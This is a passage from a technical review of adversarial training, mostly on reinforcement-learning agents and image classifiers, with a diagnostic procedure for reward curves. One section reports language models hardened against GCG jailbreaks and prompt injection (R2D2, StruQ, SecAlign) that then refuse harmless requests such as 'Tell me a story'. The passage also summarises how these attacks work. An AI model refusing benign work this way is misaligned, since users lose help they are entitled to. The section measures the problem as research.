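The CartPole runs cannot settle the question, because they used the same four values of p as the Atari runs. The agents recovered fairly quickly at 0.2 and 0.4 and did not recover at 0.8 and 1 within the training observed. A limit of 0.45, 0.5 or 0.75 would fit these results. The results also don't establish a sharp limit, since recovery might just become slower as p rises. Neither paper reports how many training runs each curve is based on, and deep reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between random seeds.

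### The early peak and the replay buffer

In the CartPole curves at p = 0.8 and 1, the return peaked early in the attack and then fell. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peak to clean experience left in the replay buffer from before the attack. The effect faded about 50,000 steps after the attack began, and their buffer holds 50,000 records.

The buffer works as a queue in which each new record pushes out the oldest. After 10,000 attacked steps, four fifths of the buffer still dates from before the attack, and after 50,000 none of it does. For a buffer that is full when the attack begins, the clean share is:

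| Steps since the attack began | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 92% | 84% | 80% |
| 25,000 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 50,000 and later | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Early in a run at p = 1, the agent acts entirely under attack but trains mostly on clean experience. The training data reflects p only after the buffer has turned over. A run stopped at 20,000 steps could therefore make training under constant attack look better than it is.

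The match between 50,000 records and 50,000 steps is good circumstantial evidence for this explanation. A direct test would change the buffer size, but the paper lists only one. With 25,000 records, the peak should vanish after about 25,000 steps, and with 100,000 it should last about twice as long as it did.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt the majority rule. Clean records lose their majority after 25,000 steps at p = 1 and after about 31,000 at p = 0.8. If the majority mattered, the decline should start around then, well before the last old record has gone. A decline at around 50,000 steps fits better with the idea that even a small supply of clean experience helps. This is weak evidence, because a network takes time to unlearn and a smoothed curve lags behind the agent's performance.

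The composition of the training data changed during training, even though the attack stayed the same. A reader who doesn't know the buffer's size could easily misread the rise and fall in return as overfitting from training for too long.

### Overfitting or failure to learn

The failed runs at 0.8 and 1 are the closest these papers come to evidence that frequent attacks make an agent overfit. The clean return fell severely in the Atari tests, as expected if the agent had overfitted. But the attacked return also stayed low, and an agent that had fitted the attack should have earned more under it.

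Overfitting to the attack is a hard way to explain poor returns both with and without the attack. In the left-right task at p = 0.8, any policy with a clean return of 2 or less earns at least 6.8 under attack, so no mixture of obeying and inverting does badly on both. Atari games allow many more ways to play badly, and the simplest explanation for an agent that does poorly in both conditions is that it failed to learn a working policy for either.

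A DQN can fail like this for several reasons. Errors in its value estimates feed into later targets. Its replay buffer mixes perturbations aimed at several versions of its weights. Bad actions also take it into bad positions, where it collects little experience of good play. The runs may also have been too short. Behzadan and Munir claim only that the agents did not recover during the experiments.

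The attack is less likely to have made good play impossible. A change of one grey level leaves the ball and paddle clearly visible, and it would hardly affect a policy that first rounded the pixels to a few widely spaced shades. A policy could therefore probably have earned a high return under attack at every p, but training failed to find one.

One reading of the attacked tests still allows for overfitting. An ordinary DQN may earn almost nothing when FGSM perturbs every frame. If the agents trained at p = 0.8 and p = 1 did somewhat better than that, as the 2017 paper's general claim implies, they had learned something that helps under attack but no longer played well on clean frames. They could then have overfitted a little and failed to learn much else. Results for each p would help to decide, but the paper doesn't report them.

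### The same test with other algorithms

Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide a clearer case of failure to learn. They trained simulated robots with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh experience rather than a replay buffer, and attacked either 50% or 100% of the training steps. The attack searched within the budget for the observation that the agent's value function rated lowest. The table shows the returns on clean inputs and under this type of attack.

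| Robot | Inputs | Ordinary training | 50% of steps attacked | 100% of steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | Clean | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| One-legged hopper | Attacked | 1,799 | 69 | 4 |
| Two-legged walker | Clean | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Two-legged walker | Attacked | 4,589 | −11 | −112 |
| Humanoid | Clean | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |
| Humanoid | Attacked | 5,495 | 198 | 140 |

The attack hardly affected the ordinary walker, which still earned a reward of 4,589, but a walker trained under the same type of attack couldn't walk. The policy trained under attack had not fitted the attack, because the ordinary policy would have earned thousands more. This comparison is slightly loose, since each agent faces an attack computed from its own value function. An overwritten replay buffer can't be the cause either, because PPO doesn't use one.

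Attacking half the steps was enough to ruin these agents, but that doesn't establish a limit near 0.5. The only runs were at 50% and 100%, so we can't tell whether 40% would have worked.

The same paper also tested deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which does use a replay buffer, and the outcome depended on the task. With every training step attacked, the hopper's clean return was 973, against 3,302 for an ordinary agent. On InvertedPendulum, a version of the cart and pole in which the agent chooses how hard to push, the clean return stayed at the maximum of 1,000. Each figure is for the agent with the median result under attack out of 11 training runs. On all five tasks, the clean returns printed for the 50% agents match those of the ordinary agents to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, so only the 100% figures are safe to use.

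So p = 1 does not always destroy clean play, and other experiments support this. Kos and Song retrained a Pong agent with FGSM on every frame until it played well again. Their algorithm, A3C, learns from several copies of the game at once and has no replay buffer. The Behzadan and Munir survey also describes work by Pattanaik and colleagues, who retrained agents under constant attack and found them more resilient afterwards. They used DDPG and double DQN, which is closely related to the algorithm that failed on Breakout and Pong. However, when Zhang and colleagues tested DDPG agents trained this way, they found the method not very effective in many environments.

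The co-trained attacker in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues also perturbs every step. A hopper with a memory earned 3,487 on clean inputs after training against it, compared with 3,060 for one trained without an attack. Its worst return under six attacks was 1,224, versus 784 for the other hopper. A four-legged walker without a memory earned 4,894 on clean inputs after training against the attacker, compared with 5,687 for an ordinary walker. Both agents trained under this attack learned to move, even though it was constant and much stronger than FGSM.

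These results make it hard to treat p as the cause of the failures. The algorithm, the task, the way the attacker changes and the timing of the attacks all seem to matter as much. According to the survey, Kos and Song got little effect from perturbing one frame in every N during training. Reusing the last perturbation on the frames in between was almost as effective as computing a new one for every frame, and perturbing only when the value function was high worked better still. In tests on trained agents, Lin and colleagues found that well-timed attacks on 25% of observations did as much damage as attacks on all of them. An agent attacked at random times with p = 0.2 may therefore be harmed less than one attacked equally often at critical moments.

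### Replications with current algorithms

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of p values with a current algorithm, although Behzadan and Munir released their code, *rlattack dev*, with example commands for training at p = 0.2 and p = 1. Hammerer and Brunori, in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinfrocement Learning*, adapted it to the Atari games Pong and Seaquest. They ran short of memory and had to stop saving training progress, so each of their attack runs starts with an untrained agent and can't be used to tell whether a trained one recovers. They report no returns in their notes.

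*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that work on the ratio and timing of attacks mostly aims to make attacks efficient or hard to detect. Its method builds on soft actor-critic, an algorithm with a replay buffer, and derives the attacker from the agent's value function without extra interaction with the environment. Earlier methods that alternate between training the agent and training the attacker had been limited to algorithms without a buffer. Those methods train the attacker against a fixed agent, whereas an agent that trains from a buffer keeps changing.

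Recent work does show agents losing return to an attacker and then recovering it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) trains a PPO agent to land a spacecraft, first under random disturbances and then against a learned adversary. The adversary found sequences that badly degraded the agent's performance while staying within the bounds of the random disturbances, and the agent then learned to counter them. The curve falls and recovers because the agent and adversary take turns training, so it resembles the Atari curves at 0.2 and 0.4 but has a different cause. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts from trained agents, but varies how much reward the attacker must leave the agent able to earn. Intermediate settings did best.

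The missing experiment is small by present standards. It would run CartPole at p = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 as well as the original values, with many seeds, at least two buffer sizes and, for comparison, an algorithm without a buffer. It would record clean and attacked return throughout.

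## The same failure in image classifiers and language models

An image classifier is easier to diagnose than a policy because every image has a correct label and the experimenter can set aside a fixed test set. This makes accuracy on clean and attacked images simple to measure at any point in training. Researchers have distinguished three easily confused failures in classifiers: label leaking and catastrophic overfitting, in which the classifier fits the attack, and robust overfitting, in which it fits the training images.

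### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016) trained a large network on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. They replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions computed from the network's current weights. The table shows accuracy on separate test images, with ε measured in steps on the 256-level pixel scale.

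| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained with FGSM scored up to 12 percentage points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. For a classifier, FGSM follows the gradient of the loss for the true label, so the perturbation depends on that label. With a two-label linear classifier wᵀx, for example, FGSM adds the pattern ε · sign(w) to every image of one class and subtracts it from every image of the other. A network that learns to detect this pattern can work out the label without the rest of the image.

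The other attack in the table takes one step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It never uses the true label, and accuracy under it was four or five points below clean accuracy, as expected of an attack. The leaking also disappeared when the attacker took several small steps, presumably because these perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

Leaking hardly affected clean accuracy, which was 76.6% with it and 77.3% without. The agent that reads the marker in the left-right task likewise keeps its full clean return. Comparing attacked with clean accuracy can also fail to reveal the leak. Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in a handwritten-digit classifier, meaning that the classifier got those images right only when the attacker had used the true label. The attack caused far more than 79 errors, so attacked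 accuracy was still below clean accuracy and the leak had gone unnoticed.

A network can avoid label leaking and still be protected against only a narrow range of attacks. Training on single steps towards the least likely label gave 74% accuracy under that attack at ε = 16. When the attacker repeated the step in small increments, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also observed that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, unlike Kos and Song's Pong agent.

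### Catastrophic overfitting

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual multi-step attack. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, takes another, and clips the total change to the budget. Each step needs an extra pass through the network, so training on a one-step attack takes much less compute. In catastrophic overfitting, a classifier trained this way stays accurate under one-step attacks but suddenly loses its accuracy under multi-step ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes this accuracy falling to nearly zero. In a run from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), the fall came in the ninth epoch (pass through the training images), with ε = 16/255 and a one-step attack that started from a random point.

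FGSM computes one gradient at the clean image and takes a single step to the edge of the permitted region. The network can lower its training loss by making that one point harmless, which is easier than making the whole region safe. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step and finds harmful points that FGSM misses.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found an early sign of this failure by computing attacks on one network and using them on another. An adversarially trained network classified 82.7% of images correctly when the FGSM perturbations came from another adversarially trained network, but only 66.7% when they came from an ordinary one. For an ordinary network, the figures were 31.6% and 16.2%. FGSM was therefore weaker when its gradients came from an adversarially trained network. They suggest that adversarial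 training turns the gradient at the clean image towards less harmful points. If so, some of the rise in accuracy under a recomputed attack comes from the attack becoming weaker.

Lin describes a feedback loop. Some perturbations computed to mislead the classifier fail to do so. Training on these failed attacks distorts the boundary between classes, which produces more of them. Lin prevented the collapse by suppressing these examples, which is better evidence for the explanation than seeing them appear at the same time as the collapse.

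Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, connect the collapse to gradients concentrated on a few pixels. They measure concentration by

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

where g is the gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of its components and ‖g‖₂ is its length. PR₁ runs from 1, when a single pixel value matters, to the number of inputs d, when all matter equally. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is √(PR₁/d).

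A small colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has d = 3,072. If nearly all the gradient lies evenly on 30 of those values, PR₁ is about 30, and the FGSM step is about 84 degrees from the direction in which the loss rises fastest. FGSM changes every value by the full ε, so most of its movement is in values where the gradient is close to zero.

In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, accuracy under 50-step PGD collapsed after training with a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value. It stayed stable in a separate run, trained and tested with a limit of 32/255 on the total length of the perturbation. The two runs differ in the size of the attack as well as its shape. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 14 times longer than 32/255, so the second run may have stayed stable simply because its attack was much weaker. The explanation gets more support from a second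 result, in which they adjusted the shape of the limit to the measured concentration, avoided the collapse and kept competitive robustness.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is slower and occurs even when training uses a strong multi-step attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 8/255. They reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on attacked test images reached its minimum of 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

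The error on attacked test images rose by 6.6 percentage points on a dataset of house numbers and by 22.8 points on ImageNet, where the final error also varied widely between epochs. On CIFAR-10, the drop in learning rate determined when the error began to rise but was not the underlying cause. When Rice and colleagues lowered the rate more smoothly, the error curve became smoother, but the error still rose in the end and its minimum was higher.

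The network failed to generalise to new images. The same type of attack was used on the training and test images, so robust overfitting is not overfitting to the attack in the sense used for policies.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the network no longer using features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. Early in training, wheels help the network rule out birds and frogs. Later, the network can reduce its remaining training loss by ignoring wheels, because they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. It then relies on features specific to one class and becomes easier to fool on new images.

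They tracked this with a score for how far different classes rely on the same features, and found that the score and the accuracy under attack fell together:

| Training ε | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack | Shared-feature score, best | Shared-feature score, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

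Larger budgets worsen robust overfitting only up to a point. The effect was mild at ε = 2/255 and grew up to 8/255, the usual maximum in this field. Above that, the loss of accuracy shrank from 5.3 points to 4.6 and then 3.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that very strong attacks stop the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose.

They also analyse an artificial problem with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has average strength μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the classes' own features and w₂ to shared ones. Under the worst attack, its average lead over the strongest rival class works out as

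w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

The attacker removes 2ε from each bracket by weakening the evidence for the right class and strengthening the evidence for its rival. The shared features lose a further σ/√π because each of an image's two shared features counts against one rival, and the strongest rival is the one opposed by the weaker feature.

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the second bracket becomes negative once ε exceeds about 0.36, while the first stays positive up to 0.5. For ε between those values, training for the largest average lead sets w₂ to zero. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that a positive w₂, up to the size of w₁, makes a correct answer under attack more likely, so the change that lowers the loss also lowers accuracy under attack. But the model has no finite training set, so it cannot explain why accuracy on training images improves while accuracy on test images falls. Lin's explanation,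 which does address this, is that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve memorising particular training patterns too closely.

### What carries over to policies

Most policies have no fixed training set to memorise. In CartPole, every episode produces new observations, and even a replay buffer keeps each record only for a while. Robust overfitting in the strict sense requires an agent to train repeatedly on limited experience, such as a recorded dataset or a small set of game levels, and to be tested on separate experience.

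Training return also differs from both a classifier's training accuracy and its test accuracy. The agent usually earns it on new episodes, before training on them, whereas training accuracy is measured on images the classifier may have memorised. But training return isn't a held-out measure either, because the environment and the attack are the ones used in training. In robust overfitting, performance keeps improving on the training images while it gets worse on test images. A falling training return is therefore not equivalent to the falling test performance that Rice and colleagues found, even if the curves look alike.

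The data also depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, a CartPole agent under attack may train mostly with a falling pole. A classifier's mistakes don't change which image it sees next, so two versions can be tested on the same images. But two versions of a policy that start from the same position may soon be in different states, so a fall in return can reflect both worse decisions and harder situations.

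Label leaking applies only partly to reinforcement-learning policies. To avoid it, Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the predicted one, which is essentially what the usual FGSM attack on a policy already does. An attacker that takes its gradients through a frozen copy of a good policy is closer to the leaking case. The copy's preferred action is usually correct and doesn't change as the agent learns, so the agent might learn to infer that action from the perturbation. It would then earn a high return under attack that depended on information in the perturbation.

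Adversarial training with the predicted label has its own drawback, which is that it can leave a classifier only slightly more robust. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network this way, its accuracy under FGSM was 43% at ε = 2 and 40% at ε = 16, compared with 41% and 37% without adversarial training. Kos and Song did obtain a resistant agent with FGSM, so this weakness doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning.

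Catastrophic overfitting could occur in a policy trained with FGSM, particularly one that reads images. A typical Atari agent takes in 28,224 pixel values, so a gradient concentrated in a few pixels can be almost perpendicular to the FGSM step. CartPole has only four inputs, so the angle can't exceed 60 degrees. In either task, catastrophic overfitting would leave the return under FGSM high, and only a multi-step attack would expose it. The agents that Behzadan and Munir trained at p = 0.8 and 1 don't fit this pattern, because their return under FGSM was low. The agents that recovered at 0.2 and 0.4 might have overfitted this way, because a test with FGSM could not have revealed it.

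### Language models that refuse harmless requests

Adversarial training usually teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker has disguised them or added text to them. A model that refused everything would score perfectly against such attacks. Performance on harmless requests is the counterpart of clean return, and several studies have found that it falls after adversarial training.

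Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones used in training, and counted how many each model answered. One model had been trained with R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to append to the request. Their own methods, CAT and CAPO, instead perturb the numerical vectors that represent the words. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, while CAPO keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

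| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, ordinary | 100% | 75% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini, ordinary | 97.5% | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 65% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, ordinary | 100% | 70% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 100% | 5% |

The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but answered a polite one. The harmful requests in training were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands. This resembles the agent that reacts to a marker, except that the marker here is the style of the harmful requests, not the text the attacker appended. Style can't be the whole explanation, because politely worded attacks succeeded only 12.5% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 52.5% against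 ordinary Zephyr.

R2D2 produced these refusals even though seven eighths of each training batch was ordinary conversation. The refusals weren't necessary for robustness, since the Phi-3-mini model trained with CAPO resisted GCG completely and still answered 90% of the requests. There were only 40 requests, however, so the gap between this model and the original is just three answers.

The damage did not show up on MMLU, a standard benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, where the R2D2 model scored 61.7% and ordinary Zephyr 60.3%. That test left out the formatting that marks text as a conversation with a user. With the formatting restored, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions and ordinary Zephyr refused none. The Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with continuous attacks refused 217 of the exam questions, though it had answered nearly all the harmless requests,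 which suggests that a small test built around one suspected shortcut can miss others.

More recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while doing a task. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune a model on examples of such attacks. Injected instructions tend to come late in those examples, so Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and compared the refusals.

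With StruQ, the language model Llama 3 refused 6% of the MMLU questions that came first in the prompt and 90% of those that came second, compared with 0.5% and 4% without the defence. Its accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%. After SecAlign training, Mistral refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second questions. But refusing the second question is a mistake only if that question is in the part of the prompt that the model is supposed to obey. StruQ deliberately trains models to give instructions priority over anything in the data they are reading.

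Li and colleagues also tested harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. Fine-tuned models' refusals rose by at most 12 percentage points over the undefended model, and in one case they fell. The increases of 40 to 50 points that the paper highlights came from separate filters that screen prompts before the model sees them. One filter, LakeraGuard, blocked 9.1% of standard harmless prompts and 58.5% of those containing such words. It still blocked 47.7% after the researchers removed the words, so most of the increase must have come from other features of the prompts.

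*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests whether prompt-injection filters block fewer harmless prompts after training on harmless examples that look like attacks. The filters stopped blocking harmless prompts similar to the added examples, but the training did little to stop them from blocking harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They had learned to accept one more kind of prompt but still couldn't reliably distinguish harmless requests from attacks.

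## Which reward curves to record and how to read a decline

Most training programs print a curve of the agent's return in the episodes it is learning from. In adversarial training, the agent plays those episodes with exploration on and the current version of the attack running, so the curve can fall even when the policy hasn't got worse. To find out what the policy has learned, an experimenter has to pause training at intervals and test it separately. The clean return, the attacked return, and the return under one held-out attack are enough for a first diagnosis.

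### Why the training curve misleads

Exploration lowers the training return by an amount that changes over time. A DQN agent that takes 10% of its actions at random at the start and 1% at the end will probably earn more at the end, even if it prefers the same actions throughout. Exploration can also differ between an adversarial run and an ordinary one. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave agents that trained against a learned attacker a larger bonus for varying their actions, because learning was harder for them. On the hopper, the ordinary agents got no such bonus. The gap between the two training curves would therefore include both the damage from the attack and the return lost by acting more randomly.

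The attack may also grow stronger on a schedule. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Atari agents while raising ε from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of 4.5 million steps. If an agent acted on perturbed observations under a schedule like this, its training return could fall even with its weights frozen, because the perturbations would keep growing. A co-trained attacker can have the same effect without a schedule, since it learns to do more damage.

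Some attackers alter the reward. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained an agent that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent actions and rewards. During training, a population of attackers falsified some of those rewards. The agent saw the false rewards, but the training objective used the true ones, and the program stored the two separately. A plot of the false rewards could rise or fall without any change in the agent's behavior. Attacks on observations don't alter the reward, so they don't raise this problem.

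### The recording procedure

Before the attack begins, the experimenter saves the policy and measures all three returns, with the attacks at the full strength that training will eventually use. This saved policy is the baseline for everything that follows. Then, at fixed intervals (every 2% to 5% of training is a reasonable choice):

1. Save the agent's weights, the attacker's weights if it has any, and any running averages that the program uses to rescale observations.
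2. Stop all learning. Test episodes must not change the agent, the attacker or the running averages, and they must stay out of the replay buffer.
3. Switch off exploration.
4. Play the same list of episode seeds, say 50, under each of the three conditions. Keep p and ε the same at every checkpoint.
5. Do all of this for at least five training seeds.

An episode seed fixes the random numbers in one episode, such as the pole's starting angle. Reusing the same list of seeds makes comparisons between policies more precise. If episode rewards have a standard deviation of 100, the difference between two averages of 50 unrelated episodes has a standard error of 20. If the rewards from episodes with the same seed have a correlation of 0.75, the standard error is 10. The gain is smaller in long games, because two policies that start in the same position soon reach different ones.

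A training seed fixes the agent's initial weights and the random choices made during learning. Playing more episodes with one trained agent gives more information about that agent, but doesn't show whether another training run would have had the same result. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setup and reported the one with median robustness, and Li and colleagues trained 17 agents for each of their robot-control setups.

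How to switch off exploration depends on the policy. For a DQN, it means removing the random actions or, with NoisyNet, the noise in the weights. A PPO policy is random by design, and experimenters often test it by always taking its most likely action. But if the policy is robust because it is unpredictable, like the random policy in the three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues, always taking the most likely action tests a different, more vulnerable policy. It is then better to keep sampling from the policy and remove only the randomness that training adds.

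For a recomputed attack, the test should take gradients through the checkpoint's own weights. If the attacker is trained alongside the agent, the test should run the agent against both the current attacker and one saved earlier, because only comparing the two returns can show whether the agent has got worse or the attacker has got better.

The held-out attack should have the same budget as the training attack but work differently. The experimenter should not use it to train the policy, choose settings or decide when to stop. If the experimenter picks a checkpoint for its high return under some attack, that return is biased upwards, so a fair final test needs another attack.

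The computation needed at each checkpoint depends mostly on the held-out attack. On CartPole, running 50 episodes under each of three conditions takes at most 75,000 steps per checkpoint and involves no learning. Stronger attacks need training. Robust Sarsa, from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, learns to estimate how good each action is for the agent and uses that estimate to steer the agent towards bad actions. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 of these estimates for every agent they tested and reported the lowest return. When an attack takes this much computation, it makes sense to record the clean and attacked returns often and the held-out return at only a few checkpoints.

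### Patterns in the three curves

The attacked return drops as soon as the attack begins, so the table compares the attacked and held-out returns with the baseline policy's return under the same attack. It compares the clean return with the baseline's return on clean inputs.

| Clean return | Attacked return | Held-out return | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Up | Up | Useful robustness |
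| Down | Up | Flat or down | Overfitting to the attack |
| Steady | Up | Flat or down | Protection against the training attack only |
| Down | Up | Up | The price of worst-case training, or a policy that reacts less to its input |
| Steady | Down | Steady | A strengthening attacker |
| Down | Down | Down | Failed learning, an unsolvable task or a strengthening attacker |
| Down, then up | Down, then up | Often the same | Adaptation |
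| Repeated rises and falls | Repeated rises and falls | Varies | Agent and attacker chasing each other |

Overfitting is clearest when the return under attack rises while the clean return falls. This happens in the left-right task when the agent learns to invert its observations. But an agent that learns to read the marker in that task keeps its full clean return, so its overfitting shows up only under the held-out attack.

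When both returns fall, the baseline policy is the most useful comparison. If it earns more than the trained agent under the current attack, learning has failed, because training moved away from a better policy. If the trained agent still does well against an attacker saved earlier, the attacker has probably become stronger. The remaining possibility is that the attack has removed information the agent needs, so no policy can do well. An experimenter can check this by lowering ε in a separate run. It is hard to prove that a task is unsolvable this way, but there is good evidence for it if lowering ε raises the return while larger networks and longer runs at the original ε all end at the same return.

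Li and colleagues report a case in which returns were low both with and without an attack. RADIAL-DQN, an earlier method, penalises an agent when a perturbation within the budget could make another action look better than the one it prefers, and a setting c controls how strict the penalty is. On RoadRunner, an Atari game, RADIAL-DQN with c = 0.5 earned 46,224 on clean inputs and 45,990 under an attack with ε = 1/255. With c = 0.75, it earned 3,992 on clean inputs and exactly 3,992 in each of six tests under attack. This second agent was robust in a narrow sense, since the perturbations apparently did not affect its score, but an ordinary DQN earned 41,492 on clean inputs. The gap between clean and attacked returns, taken alone, would make the c = 0.75 agent look successful.

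Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to an overly strict penalty that pushed the agent into a simple, low-scoring policy. That is plausible for c = 0.75, but it can't explain why a weaker penalty, c = 0.25, also gave a low clean return of 14,678, with almost no loss under attack. The method may just be unstable on this game.

When Behzadan and Munir attacked 20% or 40% of observations, both returns fell and then recovered. Until the recovery starts, the curves look the same as those of a run that never recovers, so an experimenter can't tell adaptation from failure.

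Repeated rises and falls suggest that the agent keeps losing its old defences as it learns to beat new versions of the attacker. Plotting the attacker's reward adds no evidence, since it is usually the negative of the agent's, but playing saved agents against saved attackers can show whether this is happening. If an agent from late in training loses to an early attacker that a previous version had learned to resist, the agent and attacker are cycling. The checkpoints have to be close together, because a cycle that lasts 50,000 steps appears as a flat line when sampled every 50,000 steps.

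### Does a falling training reward mean overfitting?

Suppose a CartPole agent trains with every observation under attack. Its training return rises to 350 and then falls to 200, and the experimenter concludes that the constant attack has made it overfit.

If the attacker is fixed, a falling attacked return is evidence against overfitting, because the attacked return rises in every row of the table that involves overfitting. The experimenter should first check that ε and the amount of exploration stayed the same. If they did, failed learning is the most likely cause. A low clean return alone wouldn't change this diagnosis much, because a policy that has stopped working usually does badly on clean inputs too.

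If the attacker changes during training, the agent's training return may fall because the agent has overfitted to an earlier version of the attacker. To support this explanation, the experimenter would have to show that the agent still earns a high return against the old attacker but a low one against others that are no stronger. The experimenter can measure an attacker's strength by how much it lowers the baseline policy's return. If two attackers lower that return equally and the trained agent resists only the one it trained against, it has overfitted to that attacker.

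### Telling a trend from noise

The numbers in this example are invented. Five CartPole agents, A to E, train against a fixed attacker with different training seeds, and the experimenter tests each agent at six checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The table gives the clean return at every checkpoint and the slope of all three returns, which is the average change from one checkpoint to the next.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Clean slope | Attacked slope | Held-out slope |
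|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 470 | 430 | 440 | 390 | 380 | −20.9 | +38.6 | −4 |
| B | 490 | 440 | 460 | 400 | 410 | 350 | −24.3 | +39.4 | −9 |
| C | 470 | 480 | 450 | 460 | 440 | 450 | −6.0 | +6.3 | +1 |
| D | 500 | 460 | 410 | 420 | 360 | 340 | −31.1 | +47.4 | −12 |
| E | 460 | 470 | 440 | 390 | 400 | 360 | −21.7 | +34.3 | −6 |
| Mean | 480 | 464 | 438 | 422 | 400 | 376 | −20.8 | +33.2 | −6 |

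A moving average makes a single run easier to read. Agent B's clean return rises twice on its way down, from 440 to 460 and from 400 to 410. Averaging each group of three neighbouring checkpoints gives 463, 433, 423 and 387, with no rises. But smoothing makes changes appear later, and neighbouring averages share two of their three checkpoints, so four falling averages are weaker evidence than four independent measurements. It is better to smooth only the plot and calculate the slope from the raw returns.

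The slope comes from fitting a straight line by least squares:

b = Σ (t − t̄)(Rₜ − R̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t is the checkpoint number, Rₜ is the return at that checkpoint, and t̄ and R̄ are the averages of t and Rₜ. For agent A, the numerator is −365 and the denominator is 17.5, so b is −20.9.

Each of the five training seeds gives one slope. For the clean return, the slopes have a mean of −20.8 and a standard deviation s of 9.2. The 95% interval is the mean ± 2.78 · s/√5, where 2.78 is the value from Student's t-distribution for five runs. This gives −32.2 to −9.4, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance differences between seeds. The interval for the attacked return is +13.6 to +52.8.

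The interval for the held-out slopes runs from −12.1 to +0.1. This rules out any rise comparable to the gain under the training attack, but doesn't establish that the held-out return is falling. These agents have overfitted to the training attack, since the attacked return rose while the clean return fell and the held-out return did not improve.

The differences between the seeds support this diagnosis. Agent D gained most under the attack and lost most on clean inputs, while agent C hardly changed on either. We would expect this if one learned response caused both changes. Relying on one run is also risky, because someone who had trained only agent C would have found no problem, however many test episodes they played.

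A straight line fitted to the whole reward curve can be flat even when reward fell and then recovered, so the experimenter should also calculate the slope over recent checkpoints, in a window whose length they chose before training. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. When there is no real trend, a 95% interval for the slope lies wholly below zero about 2.5% of the time, so 20 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of experiments.

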